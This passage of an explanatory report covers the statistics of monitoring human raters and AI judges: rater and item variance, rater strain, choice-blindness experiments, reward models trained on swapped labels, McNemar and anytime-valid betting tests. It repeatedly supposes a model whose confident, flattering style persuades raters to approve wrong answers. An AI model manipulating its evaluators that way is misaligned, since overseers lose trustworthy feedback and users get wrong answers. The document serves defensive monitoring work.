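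These results make a rise of 5 to 10 points in the false-approval rate plausible when a model argues for its answers, and larger rises possible when training rewards persuasion or evaluators cannot check the facts. They do not establish how much an ordinary update changes the rate, because most of the experiments told the AI to persuade, and a more capable model may earn its reward by being right, as happened when Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages. A monitor that can detect a 5-point rise is a reasonable goal. Detecting a 1-point rise takes more trusted labels than most projects can afford, even though a rise that small could still affect training.

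Small shifts can also add up. Suppose that each of five updates raises the false-approval rate by 2 points, starting from 41%. With 1,540 judgments per version, a monitor would detect each rise only about 20% of the time by comparing each version with the one before. Comparing the fifth update with the original model would detect the full 10-point rise almost every time. For a fair comparison, a company should keep the original model's answers and have its current evaluators judge old and new answers together, without knowing which are which.

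## Human ratings of language models: how many raters, items and time periods

The estimate that 1,540 judgments per group can reveal a 5-point rise in the false-approval rate assumes that the judgments are independent, which they rarely are. If a company collects 2,000 judgments from 20 raters, 100 from each, every set of 100 reflects one person's tastes and habits. Judgments of the same item also resemble one another, as do judgments from the same week.

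If one rater supplied all 2,000 judgments, the company would know very precisely how that person responds to a new model, but almost nothing about how anyone else does. That rater might like the model's confident tone, while another might find it irritating. Having 20 raters reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it, because further judgments from the same 20 people reveal little about how a twenty-first would respond.

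### The variance of a difference

In a crossed design, every rater judges every item under both conditions. Here the conditions are an old and a new model, and the items are questions that both models answered wrongly. A rater who is lenient toward everything approves more answers from both models, so the leniency cancels out when we subtract one approval rate from the other. But the difference between the two rates also varies from rater to rater, and this variation does not cancel. One rater's approval rate may be 20 percentage points higher for the new model, while another's is the same for both. The difference also varies between items and between periods, such as weeks or months.

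With R raters, I items, T periods and n judgments per condition, the variance of the average difference is

σ²(rater)/R + σ²(item)/I + σ²(period)/T + 2σ²(residual)/n

The first three standard deviations (σ) describe how much the true difference varies across raters, items and periods. The residual is the noise left in a single judgment, and the factor of 2 is there because each condition has its own n noisy judgments. Only the last term contains n, so extra judgments leave the other three terms unchanged unless they come from new raters, items or periods.

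Designers of psychological tests have long planned their studies by estimating each source of variance from existing data, then dividing it by the number of levels that the planned design would average over. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) applies this method to AI systems that label and judge text. The paper notes that researchers in the classical studies with human raters used this calculation to choose how many raters, items and occasions to include with the resources they had.

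### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that the difference has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across raters, 15 across items and 2 across periods, with a residual standard deviation of 45 points per judgment. If the average rise were 5 points, a standard deviation of 10 would put about two thirds of raters between a fall of 5 points and a rise of 15. The residual is large because a single yes-or-no verdict is very noisy.

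The table compares two designs, each with 100 items and 4 periods. Variances are in squared percentage points.

| | Calculation | 20 raters, 2,000 judgments per condition | 80 raters, 8,000 judgments per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 10² / R | 5.00 | 1.25 |
| Items | 15² / 100 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Periods | 2² / 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Residual | 2 × 45² / n | 2.03 | 0.51 |
| Total variance | | 10.28 | 5.01 |
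| Standard error | square root of the total | 3.2 points | 2.2 points |
| Smallest shift detectable at 80% power | 2.8 × standard error | 9.0 points | 6.3 points |

The smaller design can reliably detect a shift of about 9 points. If its 2,000 judgments per condition were independent, it could detect a shift of 4.4 points from a baseline of 41%, but they carry only as much information as about 480 independent judgments.

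Raters contribute almost half of the variance in the smaller design, so hiring more of them helps. With 80 raters, the 100 items become the largest source of variance. Adding raters can't reduce the smallest detectable shift below 5.0 points, mainly because of the items, or raise the power to detect a 4-point shift above about 60%. With unlimited raters and items, the smallest detectable shift would still be 2.8 points because there are only four periods.

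A company can also detect smaller shifts without collecting more judgments, by spreading them over more raters and items. If 80 raters make 2,000 judgments per condition on 400 items, each rater judges 25 items and each item gets five ratings. The smallest detectable shift falls to 6.2 points, slightly smaller than with 8,000 judgments on 100 items. The cost of training 80 people and establishing trusted labels for 400 questions offsets part of the savings. Detecting a 5-point shift would take roughly 100 raters, 500 items and 5,000 judgments per condition, over three times the number of judgments from the independent calculation.

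The rater term can arguably be left out if these 20 people are the company's whole workforce and it only wants to know whether their judgments have shifted, because they are then not a sample from a larger group. Without that term, the smaller design can detect a 6.4-point shift. But the conclusion would apply only to those 20 people, and annotation projects often change their staff.

Dependence matters less when each rater supplies only a few judgments. In the reading experiments by Wen and colleagues, roughly 100 wrong answers per model were spread over 35 evaluators. With the standard deviations above, the residual would account for more than 80% of the variance, so the earlier estimate that such a study can detect about 19 points still holds. The formula that assumes independent judgments becomes misleading as a monitor collects thousands of judgments from the same people.

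### Splitting a budget between raters and items

Real rating data suggest that the example's values are plausible. In *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) reviewed human evaluations of language systems from a major 2019 conference. They found that 69% of the experiments used 100 items or fewer and 57% collected three ratings per item. They then estimated how ratings vary in several large data sets and used the estimates to simulate experiments.

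In their high-variance setting, which was typical of most of the data sets, the difference between two systems had a standard deviation of 0.11 across workers and 0.14 across items, on a scale from 0 to 1. The residual standard deviation was 0.26, smaller than in the example above, where raters give yes-or-no verdicts instead of graded scores. An experiment with 3 workers and 100 items had too little power unless the true difference was about 0.2 or more.

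With the same values, the variance formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 0.19, close to the simulated result. The three workers contribute 86% of the variance, so replacing the 100 items with an unlimited number would lower that difference only to 0.18. In a low-variance setting, Card and colleagues found that detecting a difference of 0.05 with 100 items still took ten or more ratings per item.

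The best split between raters and items also depends on what the evaluation measures. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated two models and a pool of human raters. One model's responses followed the same distribution as the human ratings, and the other's were slightly distorted. They varied the number of items and ratings per item within a fixed budget.

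One metric measured how far each model's average response to an item was from the human average. For that metric, fewer items with more ratings each worked better, in some cases as many as 100 ratings per item. Another metric counted the items on which one model came closer to the human average than the other, and for that one, more items worked better. Small errors in an item's average often don't change which model is closer, so measuring the average more precisely adds little.

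A false-approval rate is an average over judgments. If the number of raters and the number of judgments are both fixed, the variance formula implies that one rating per item is best, because a second rating of an item uses up a judgment that could have gone to a new item. Many ratings per item are useful for monitors that look for a change in how much raters disagree about each answer.

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) also found that studies giving each document one rating were consistently more stable than studies giving half as many documents two ratings each. The researchers collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine-translated segments from professional translators, with three translators judging each document, and drew subsets of these ratings to simulate repeated studies. Their measure of stability, the stable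 ranking probability, is the chance that every significant difference between systems in one study has the same direction in a second.

These raters were experts, with only six or seven for each language pair. Riley and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over to less experienced raters or other kinds of evaluation. The result still fits the formula, because a second rating from the same small pool does not add a new rater to the study.

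Homan and colleagues treated every rating as if it came from a different person, a simplification that matters for a monitor. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) measured its effect in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They repeatedly resampled real ratings, either drawing new raters for each item or keeping the same raters across several items.

One data set contained social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. When the researchers drew raters afresh, 500 ratings were enough to show that a model with 30% of its responses distorted was less accurate than an undistorted one. They needed 2,500 when they kept the same raters within each batch. For some other measures, keeping the same raters only doubled the number of ratings needed.

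The effect was also large in a data set where 123 raters had each judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. With 20% of responses distorted, 25,000 ratings were enough to detect the loss of accuracy if the researchers drew new raters for each item. When they kept the same raters across items, even 50,000 ratings, the largest number they tried, were not enough. The exact multiples depend on the data set and the measure, but treating each judgment as independent always overestimates the monitor's power.

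### Why a shift shared by all raters is hard to interpret

None of these simulations varied the time period. Periods contributed only 10% of the variance in the smaller design of the worked example because both models' answers appeared in every period. Periods matter much more for the many companies that can only compare judgments from before and after an update.

Suppose a company shortens its deadlines in June, and all its raters become slightly more lenient as a result. Averaging over more raters won't remove this shift, because it affects every rater. If the company also updated its model at the end of May, it can't use the approval rates to separate the effects of the two changes. Even if it has 10,000 judgments from each month, it is comparing only one month before the changes with one month after.

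If the whole workforce's false-approval rate varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, for reasons unrelated to the model, the difference between two months has a standard deviation of √2 × 2, or 2.8 points. Even with unlimited raters and items, a comparison of two months could then reliably detect only shifts of about 7.9 points or more. With four months on each side, this threshold would fall to about 4 points if the months varied independently. In practice, neighboring months often resemble each other, because a deadline or a set of instructions may span several months.

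Ignoring this variation also causes many false alarms, and collecting more data makes the problem worse. With a baseline of 41% and a standard test at the 5% level that treats judgments as independent, ordinary movement between months would set off an alarm in about 23% of comparisons at 1,000 judgments a month, and in about 64% at 10,000. The larger sample lowers the threshold for an alarm but doesn't reduce the ordinary movement.

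To set the threshold properly, the monitor's operators need to know how much the rate varies when the model has not changed. They can't learn this from two months of data, but they can from a long history if the model and working conditions were stable for most of it. Otherwise they have to estimate the variation from a few periods, and because that estimate is uncertain, the test must require a larger shift. A test based on four period-by-period differences requires a measured shift of 3.18 standard errors instead of the usual 1.96.

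### Rater strain as a rival explanation

Unlike a new deadline, a change in how raters feel may leave no record. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that such changes bias the data used to train language models. It suggests that sustained stress or repeated exposure to distressing material alters what raters prefer. Strained raters might favor responses that acknowledge feelings immediately and offer unconditional validation.

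This would closely resemble manipulation by a flattering model. In both cases, many raters at once would begin to approve more answers that validate the user. But under the rater-state hypothesis, the change begins with the raters' working conditions and could happen even if the model stayed the same.

If a fraction f of judgments come from strained raters, and strain raises the probability of preferring a certain kind of response by δ, the overall preference for that kind of response rises by f × δ. With 20% of judgments affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, the rise is 3 points. Hiring more raters under the same conditions does not reduce this rise.

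Shared conditions also reduce the independent information that raters provide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate this with the Kish design effect, a standard correction for clustered samples. The correction is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of raters in each group and ρ is the correlation between the judgments of two raters in the same group. For groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, it equals 20.9, so 1,000 raters who each make one judgment provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the 3-point shift harder to measure but does not change its size.

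Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose a hypothesis without data. They chose their numbers for illustration and acknowledge that nobody has directly measured this correlation among the raters who train language models. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers review violent and abusive material. They do not show that strain changed anyone's preferences between two AI responses.

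They say the idea would be weaker if ratings stayed stable over time once researchers had accounted for the topics, the model version and changes to the instructions, or if individual raters showed no drift within a working session. Their most direct prediction is that raters will favor validating responses more the more distressing content they have seen, but testing this requires records that only the companies hold.

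The hypothesis is useful to a monitor even if it is wrong. It describes a change that would affect all raters together and favor a particular style. A monitor making a before-and-after comparison could easily mistake such a change for manipulation, and therefore needs some way to rule it out.

### Concurrent controls, staggered exposure and rotation

A concurrent control is a comparison group that the monitor measures at the same time as the new model. The simplest version is the blind comparison suggested earlier, in which the same raters judge answers from the old and new models together. If a deadline or a distressing month makes raters more lenient toward everything, approval of both models rises and the gap between them stays about the same. If only the new model gains approval for wrong answers, a general change in the raters is unlikely to be the cause.

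Riley and colleagues tested a similar arrangement, in which the same translator judged every system's version of a document. The English-German rankings were roughly twice as stable as with unrestricted assignment. For AI answers, though, a rater who sees the same question twice may remember the first verdict. The operators could instead give each rater equal numbers of old and new answers to different questions. Riley and colleagues found that this kind of balance made rankings much more stable than unrestricted assignment did, though generally less stable than having one person judge every version.

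Mixing old and new answers can understate the new model's harm if that model also changes how raters judge the old one. For example, if weeks of reading confident, flattering answers lower a rater's standards in general, the rater will also approve more of the old model's wrong answers, and the difference between the models will be too small. Detecting this requires randomly assigning some raters to a control group that never sees the new model.

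Comparing with a separate group of raters is less precise, because differences in leniency between raters no longer cancel. If raters' false-approval rates had a standard deviation of 15 points, a comparison of two groups of 10 could not reliably detect a shift smaller than about 19 points, even with unlimited judgments from each rater. With 100 raters per group, this limit would fall to about 6 points. Subtracting each rater's pre-update false-approval rate would further improve precision, to the extent that lenient raters stay lenient.

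A concurrent control can also fail to remove all of the effect of strain. If strained raters value validation more and the new model offers more of it, the difference between the models will widen in stressful weeks. This still counts as manipulation, since the model's style would be winning approval for wrong answers. But the operators should check whether the difference rises and falls with the workload, because easing the workload might reduce the problem as much as retraining the model would.

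If a company wants all of its raters to work on the new model eventually, it cannot keep a permanent control group. It can instead switch teams to the new model in different months and use the teams still waiting as controls. Suppose four teams switch one at a time, in random order, and each team's false-approval rate jumps in the month it switches. A single event that affected everyone could not produce this pattern. There are 24 possible orders, so if switching had no effect, the random order would match the order of the jumps only about 4% of the time.

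However, staggering four teams' switches a month apart takes about three months, and the company may update the model again before the last team switches. The early teams may also talk to the later ones. Staggering makes most sense when a company would introduce the new model gradually anyway. For routine monitoring, mixing old and new answers is cheaper and gives a result sooner, and a small group of unexposed raters can help check whether standards are slipping in general.

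Rater rotation, in which the operators move raters between batches of items on a schedule, helps distinguish changes in the items from differences between raters. Riley and colleagues had seven translators judge seven batches of English-German documents. The first three judged one batch, the second to fourth judged the next, and so on, so neighboring batches shared two raters. If scores fell from one batch to the next, the shared raters' scores could show whether the documents were worse or the new rater was harsher. For English-Chinese, two separate teams of three each judged their own batch, so there were no shared raters to make this comparison possible.

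Rotating raters between batches mainly keeps the arrival or departure of a few people from looking like a change in the model. For that purpose, some raters should stay on from each period to the next to give the periods a common reference, as repeated items with fixed labels (anchor items) do. Rotation cannot remove a shift that affects all raters, because they carry it from batch to batch. Operators also have to record who judged each item and when. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that timestamps are often available in RLHF data but that rater identifiers are less reliable, and Pandita and colleagues found few public data sets that let them follow a rater across items.

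## Swapped preferences that raters did not notice: which measurements can reveal a change

A monitor's power depends on the number of judgments, which statistic the monitor calculates, and what it compares that statistic with. Wu's preprint illustrates the last two. Wu studied choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's stated choice has been replaced. One experiment tested whether raters noticed such a swap. Another swapped labels in the training data for reward models and looked for measurements that revealed the damage.

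### Fifty people and 200 swapped choices

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked people which of two faces was more attractive. The researchers then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants objected to only 13% of the swaps.

Wu adapted this experiment to the rating of AI responses. Fifty paid participants, recruited through the website Prolific, each compared 20 pairs of responses. For ten of the pairs, they then saw a single response, labeled as the one they had selected, and had to justify the choice. In four of those ten cases, the response shown was the one they had rejected. Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people detected none. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 6% to 14%, which is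 somewhat too narrow because each person contributed four swaps.

One participant chose a response that explained Lucifer's title "morning star" by the brightness of Venus. When the next page showed the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised its accuracy. In 42 cases, people justified the swapped choice with details from the response they had rejected. In 69 cases, they described the response they had chosen, which was no longer on the screen, without mentioning the discrepancy.

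One rater's silence is therefore poor evidence that nothing went wrong. But 11 people did complain, and a company that collected their complaints would have had reason to investigate. If every swap had an independent 9% chance of drawing a complaint, 32 swaps would give a 95% chance of at least one complaint. Self-report can reveal a widespread fault in the rating software, as long as raters seldom complain about choices that were not swapped.

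Raters are probably less likely to notice manipulation than a swapped choice. Wu made the swaps, and no AI persuaded anyone. A rater whose choice has been swapped can notice that the screen contradicts their memory, but a rater whom a model has persuaded sees the choice they made, so there is no contradiction to notice.

The experiment also can't show how often labels are wrong in practice, since Wu decided how many to swap. But Wu cites a real scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug only by inspecting the data manually, months after its release, and correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples.

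### Failing to notice or failing to report

Some of the participants who said nothing may have noticed the swaps. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, had 41 people choose between photographs and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. After the researchers explained the swaps and showed them a sheet of all the pairs, they correctly identified 84%. Their pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened after swaps they had not reported. Ten people never mentioned a swap during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Many of the others had thought they pressed the wrong key.

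Whether people mention a mismatch also depends on how much they trust the setting. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (2025) reports that participants were more likely to do so when the experimenter seemed unreliable. Raters who assume that a company's software works may blame themselves for a mismatch.

Wu found some awareness of the swaps in 40% of participants, including nine who described them only in a questionnaire at the end. Wu considers it immaterial for training whether raters miss a wrong label or notice it and stay silent, because the same wrong label stays in the data either way. The difference does matter for monitoring, because a company can ask raters better questions. On the later sheet, participants in Grassi and colleagues' study wrongly picked only about 3% of the unswapped pairs. A company could likewise show raters a sample of their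 recorded choices after a session and ask which are wrong. This would probably work less well with paragraphs of text, which are harder to remember than photographs, and it would still not detect persuasion.

### Reward models trained on swapped labels

For the training experiment, Wu used HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic data set with 160,800 training pairs of responses, each labeled with the response that a human rater preferred. Wu swapped the labels of 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of these pairs at random and trained two reward models on the altered data, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Wu trained the smaller model five times and the larger one three times in each condition, with different random seeds, and tested them all on 8,552 pairs with unswapped labels.

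Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response that people preferred. With 10% of the labels swapped, it fell by 0.9 percentage points, which Wu calls "unlikely to trigger any quality audit". It fell by 2.5 points at 20% and 4.5 points at 30%. The reward margin, the average amount by which the preferred response outscores the other, was much more sensitive. In the smaller model, it halved when 16.3% of the labels were swapped, compared with 32.6% in the larger one.

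The two measurements differ because the usual training method treats the difference between two responses' scores, or margin, as the logarithm of the odds that people prefer the first response. If 90% of people prefer it, the margin should be ln(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.20. After random swaps of 10% of the labels, the first response wins 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time, and the margin shrinks by 31% to ln(0.82 / 0.18), or about 1.52. The model still ranks the same response first. Accuracy depends only on this ranking, and with enough data, random swaps would reverse it only if they affected more than half the labels.

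Wu found that swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping those on the 30% with the largest margins left it largely intact. Wu attributes this to small-margin pairs contributing disproportionately to what a reward model learns.

People may also be worst at noticing a swap when the choice was close. In a study by Grassi and colleagues, participants reported more swaps when they were confident in their choices. Wu found that AI judges were similarly more likely to accept a false statement about their own choice when their preference was weak. Many of these judges corrected the statement almost every time, but some relied on their written reasoning to do so. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of the false statements when its earlier reasoning was available and 51.7% when it had recorded only its choice.

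A corrupted reward model can't be used to check itself. Wu had each reward model pick the highest-scoring of up to 64 responses, then scored the picks with a clean reward model. When half the labels were swapped, the picks scored no better than random ones. But the scores the corrupted model gave its own picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from.

These results come from one data set and a preprint by a single author. Wu notes that commercial reward models typically have 7 billion to 70 billion parameters or more, and they may tolerate more corruption, as the larger of the two models did. Random swaps also imitate manipulation imperfectly, because manipulation would push labels in a consistent direction. If a confident style persuaded nearly every rater, the labels could become more consistent and the margin could grow, which a monitor that checked only for a shrinking margin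 would miss.

### Comparing two models on the same pairs

McNemar's test (1947) compares two models on the same items. It uses only the items that one model gets right and the other gets wrong, because the other items provide no evidence about which model is better.

With 10% of the labels swapped, the corrupted models ranked about 966 of the test pairs (11.3%) differently from the clean ones. A 0.9-point loss of accuracy means the clean model was right on about 522 of these and the corrupted model on about 444. If the two were equally accurate, each would be right on about 483, with a standard deviation of 15.5. The observed split is about 2.5 standard deviations from even, and a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1% of the time.

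Many comparisons of AI models discard this information by treating the two accuracies as independent, which hides real losses, as Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026). When the models are equally accurate, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is √(f / N), where f is the share of items on which they disagree and N is the number of items. For Wu's test pairs, this is 0.36 percentage points. Treating the accuracies as independent, with both models right about 67% of the time, gives 0.72 points. A company that assumed independence would need about 33,000 test pairs to match the precision that McNemar's test gets from 8,552.

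Comparing the margins pair by pair is even more sensitive, because it also uses score changes that leave the ranking intact. At 10% corruption, the margin fell by an average of 0.36 standard deviations of the pair-by-pair changes, which is about 33 standard errors with 8,552 pairs. The fall was nearly the same in all five training runs, so it was probably not a quirk of a single run. The table shows what each statistic can detect with the same pairs in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

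| Statistic | Change, in standard errors | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracies treated as independent | 1.3 | 24% |
| McNemar's test | 2.5 | 70% |
| Margins compared pair by pair | 33 | nearly 100% |

Wu paired each of five clean models with each of five corrupted ones, and McNemar's test found a significant difference in 64% of the pairs. That is close to the calculated 70%, but Wu does not report how often the test found a difference between two clean models. Retraining on the same data can change a model's accuracy slightly. If accuracy varied between clean runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the test would raise a false alarm in about 20% of comparisons between them.

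Kübler and colleagues did run this kind of check when they tested whether making a model cheaper to run had reduced its accuracy. They included four variants that in theory should not have changed it, such as running the same model again or on different hardware. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of the results still changed, but their tests correctly flagged none of the four. Two compressed versions of the same model each changed about 9% of results, but only one was significantly less accurate. The number of changed results is therefore a poor alarm unless the monitor also checks whether more of them got worse than got better.

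### Testing for changes that cancel out

A model can become better on some pairs and worse on others while its overall accuracy stays the same. The two-sample test that Wu used can detect this. Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues designed the test to compare two sets of pairwise choices, such as those of two groups of people (*Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, 2020).

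Wu compared a group of five clean models with a group of five corrupted ones, and each model cast one vote on each test pair. Suppose the clean models vote 5–0 for the preferred response in one pair and 3–2 in another, while the corrupted models vote 3–2 in the first and 5–0 in the second. Both groups have eight correct votes, so their accuracy is identical. The two-sample test in effect squares the difference between the groups on each pair before adding, so opposite changes add up instead of canceling.

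To set the threshold for an alarm, the test pools the ten votes on each pair, splits them at random into two groups of five, and recalculates the statistic. It repeats this thousands of times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled results are as large as the original result, the difference is significant at the 5% level. Wu found a significant difference at every level of corruption, including 10%.

Shuffling each pair separately treats a model's votes on different pairs as independent, but those votes all share the quirks of one training run. Shuffling whole models would be more cautious. There are 126 distinct ways to divide ten models into two groups of five, so the smallest possible p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large) is about 0.8%. With three models in each group there are only ten ways, so the p-value could not fall below 10%, however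 many pairs the models judged.

The test also needs repeated votes from each group. Rastogi and colleagues proved that with only one vote per pair from each group, no test can reliably distinguish the groups without assumptions about their preferences. If the two votes on a pair disagree, the groups may have opposite preferences, or they may both be evenly divided. Preference data for RLHF usually contain one rating per pair, so a company that wanted to use this test on human raters would have to collect several ratings of some pairs in each period. By contrast, one rating per item is usually best for monitoring the false-approval rate.

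Those repeated ratings need not cover every kind of item. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times, with some randomness, on a test of 12,032 questions, and the result never changed on 5,604 of them. Leaving these out removed almost half the test but kept 1,662 of the 1,864 changes that appeared when they compressed the model. A monitor of raters could concentrate on close calls, where Wu's swaps also did the most damage. It should still include some clear cases, because a bug that swapped labels at random would affect those too.

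### Obtaining and protecting a clean reference

All of these tests compare current data or models with a reference that is supposed to be clean. Wu points out that developers normally have no such reference. A company could create one from judgments its raters made before they saw the model under test. But older judgments may not cover the questions users now ask, and may already reflect an earlier model's influence. The company could also hire raters who have never worked with its models and take the same precautions as with trusted labels.

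Even a careful reference will contain mistakes. Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the HH-RLHF labels were wrong before any swaps, and Wu's participants agreed with the labels only 56% of the time. Random mistakes reduce power here, as they do for the false-approval rate. Swapping a further 10% of the test labels would reverse the comparison on those pairs and reduce the power of McNemar's test from 70% to about 51%.

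More data will not help if the reference contains the same corruption that the monitor is looking for. In Wu's experiment, accuracy fell by 2.5 points between clean labels and 20% corruption. A company whose reference was already 10% corrupted would see a fall of only 1.6 points when corruption reached 20%. If the reference and the new data were corrupted equally and in the same way, the monitor would have no difference to detect. The company might even get an alarm when it fixed the problem, because the repaired data would no longer match the reference.

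To protect a reference, a company can store it where the people who manage ordinary rating cannot edit it, along with a record of who made each judgment, when, and under what instructions. It should also keep the reference out of training data, since a reward model trained on those pairs could reproduce their labels without learning to judge new ones. If the company mixes reference items into ordinary work as anchors, raters should not know which ones they are.

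Keeping several references from different dates makes contamination easier to find. If current judgments match last year's reference but differ from one made three years ago, the shift may have begun before last year. New raters can then judge a sample from both references to see which they agree with. Simple inspection can also reveal a fault as large as the one in UltraFeedback, where checking 20 random examples would have turned up nine or ten with the wrong preferred response.

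## A monitor for a drifting AI judge: checking continuously without accumulating false alarms

The tests described so far analyze a fixed set of judgments once. A live project produces new judgments every day, and its operators will want to check them as they arrive. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found that a common way of doing this raised false alarms on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed.

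The procedure is a rolling z-test. It calculates how many standard errors separate the average of the most recent scores from the baseline, and raises an alarm if the difference is significant at the 5% level. When a new score arrives, the oldest one drops out and the test runs again. Li calls this the industry default, but cites no survey of companies.

### Li's experiment

The evaluator in Li's study was an AI judge, a language model that scores a product's answers. Companies often rent such a judge from a provider that can change it without notice. If the scores then fall, either the product has become worse or the judge has become stricter.

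To tell these apart, Li set aside 200 anchor items with fixed human ratings. After every fifth product answer, the current judge rescored a randomly chosen anchor, and the monitor recorded the gap between that score and the human rating. The anchors came from HelpSteer2, where people had rated answers on five criteria, including helpfulness and correctness. Li repeated the procedure with rated summaries of Reddit posts.

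The original judge was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Li collected the scores once, then used them to simulate 60 streams of 1,200 answers, with the judge changing after the 300th. One change replaced the judge with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was more lenient by up to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The other gave the original model a stricter prompt, which lowered its scores by 0.04 to 0.15 on four of the five criteria. The scores came from actual models, but Li made both changes deliberately rather than observing a provider's unannounced update.

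The table compares three tests on the HelpSteer2 anchors. The Page–Hinkley test is a classical change-point test, and Li set its threshold with 60 extra streams that contained no change. The betting test is anytime-valid, with a 10% limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

| | False alarms | Lenient judge detected | Strict prompt detected | Median delay, strict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
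| Rolling z-test | 75% | 73% | 73% | 138 answers |
| Page–Hinkley test | 8% | 8% | 65% | 530 answers |
| Betting test | 3% | 97% | 97% | 370 answers |

The rolling test's speed means little because it often raises alarms when the judge hasn't changed. It raised an alarm in all 60 streams where the judge changed, but in 16 of them the alarm came before the change. On the summaries, it raised false alarms in 67% of unchanged streams. The betting test's false alarm rate there was again 3%, and it detected the lenient judge 83% of the time and the strict prompt every time.

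These rates are approximate because they come from only 60 streams. Two false alarms in 60 are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 11%. But sampling error could not plausibly explain the rolling test's poor result.

### Why repeated looks inflate false alarms

A 5% significance level limits the false-alarm probability of a single test, but each further test raises the overall probability of a false alarm. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how this probability grows when researchers test accumulating data at regular intervals and stop at the first significant result.

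| Looks at the data | Probability of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

Ten independent tests would produce a false alarm 40% of the time. The actual figure is 19% because each look reuses the data from earlier looks. With unlimited looks, a false alarm is still certain, because the measured difference keeps fluctuating and crossing the threshold once triggers an alarm.

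A rolling window produces even more false alarms because it discards old data, so the test soon runs on entirely new scores and has another chance to err. Li's streams allowed at most 240 looks at the anchors. Based on Pocock's figures, the expected false-alarm rate for that many looks is between 37% and 53%, well below the 75% that Li found.

Repeated testing also produces false alarms in data on human choices. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, studied surveys in which people repeatedly choose between two profiles, much as raters choose between two AI replies. They simulated people who chose at random and ran an ordinary test after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. The test falsely detected a preference in about 35% of the simulations.

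Researchers often check for significance before deciding whether to collect more data. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted doing this.

Pocock's remedy is to use a stricter significance threshold at each look. With ten looks, a threshold of about 1% each time keeps the overall false-alarm probability at 5%. But the researchers must choose the number of looks in advance. Alpha spending, a method used in vaccine surveillance, relaxes this requirement, but a monitor on a live product may have no planned end.

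### Testing by betting

An anytime-valid test avoids this problem by treating the evidence as a gambler's winnings. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether the judge will approve each new wrong answer, at odds that are fair if the false-approval rate is still 41%. If the gambler thinks the rate has risen to 46%, they can place a bet that multiplies their money by 0.46/0.41, or 1.122, after each approval and by 0.54/0.59, or 0.915, after each rejection.

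The hypothesis that nothing has changed is called the null hypothesis. If it is true, the average multiplier is

0.41 × (0.46 / 0.41) + 0.59 × (0.54 / 0.59) = 0.46 + 0.54 = 1

So the gambler should expect to break even. If the rate really is 46%, approvals come more often than the odds imply, and the money tends to grow. A large fortune is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis.

Statisticians call the gambler's wealth an e-process. An e-process must never fall below zero, and if the null hypothesis is true, its expected value must be at most 1 whenever the gambler chooses to stop. The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α, where α is the false-alarm probability its operators accept. For α = 5%, the threshold is 20.

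Ville's inequality, published in 1939, guarantees that under the null hypothesis

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

To see why, imagine many gamblers who each start with $1 and plan to quit when they reach $20 or after a million bets, whichever comes first. Every bet is fair, so they finish with $1 each on average. If a fraction p of them reach $20, those winners contribute at least 20p dollars to the average, and nobody can offset this by finishing below zero. So 20p cannot exceed 1, and p cannot exceed 5%. The same argument holds for any number of bets.

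This is why the operators may check after every judgment. The 5% limit on the chance of a false alarm covers the entire future of the bet, however often they check. They may also stop early, or continue past a planned end because the result looks promising. When Molitor and colleagues applied an anytime-valid test to the same simulated choices, its false-alarm rate stayed below 5%.

Companies already use such methods for A/B tests. *Always Valid Inference* (2015) proposed p-values that users of a testing dashboard could check continuously. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a continuous monitoring service on Adobe's platform and evaluates it on thousands of real experiments.

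### How long the bet takes

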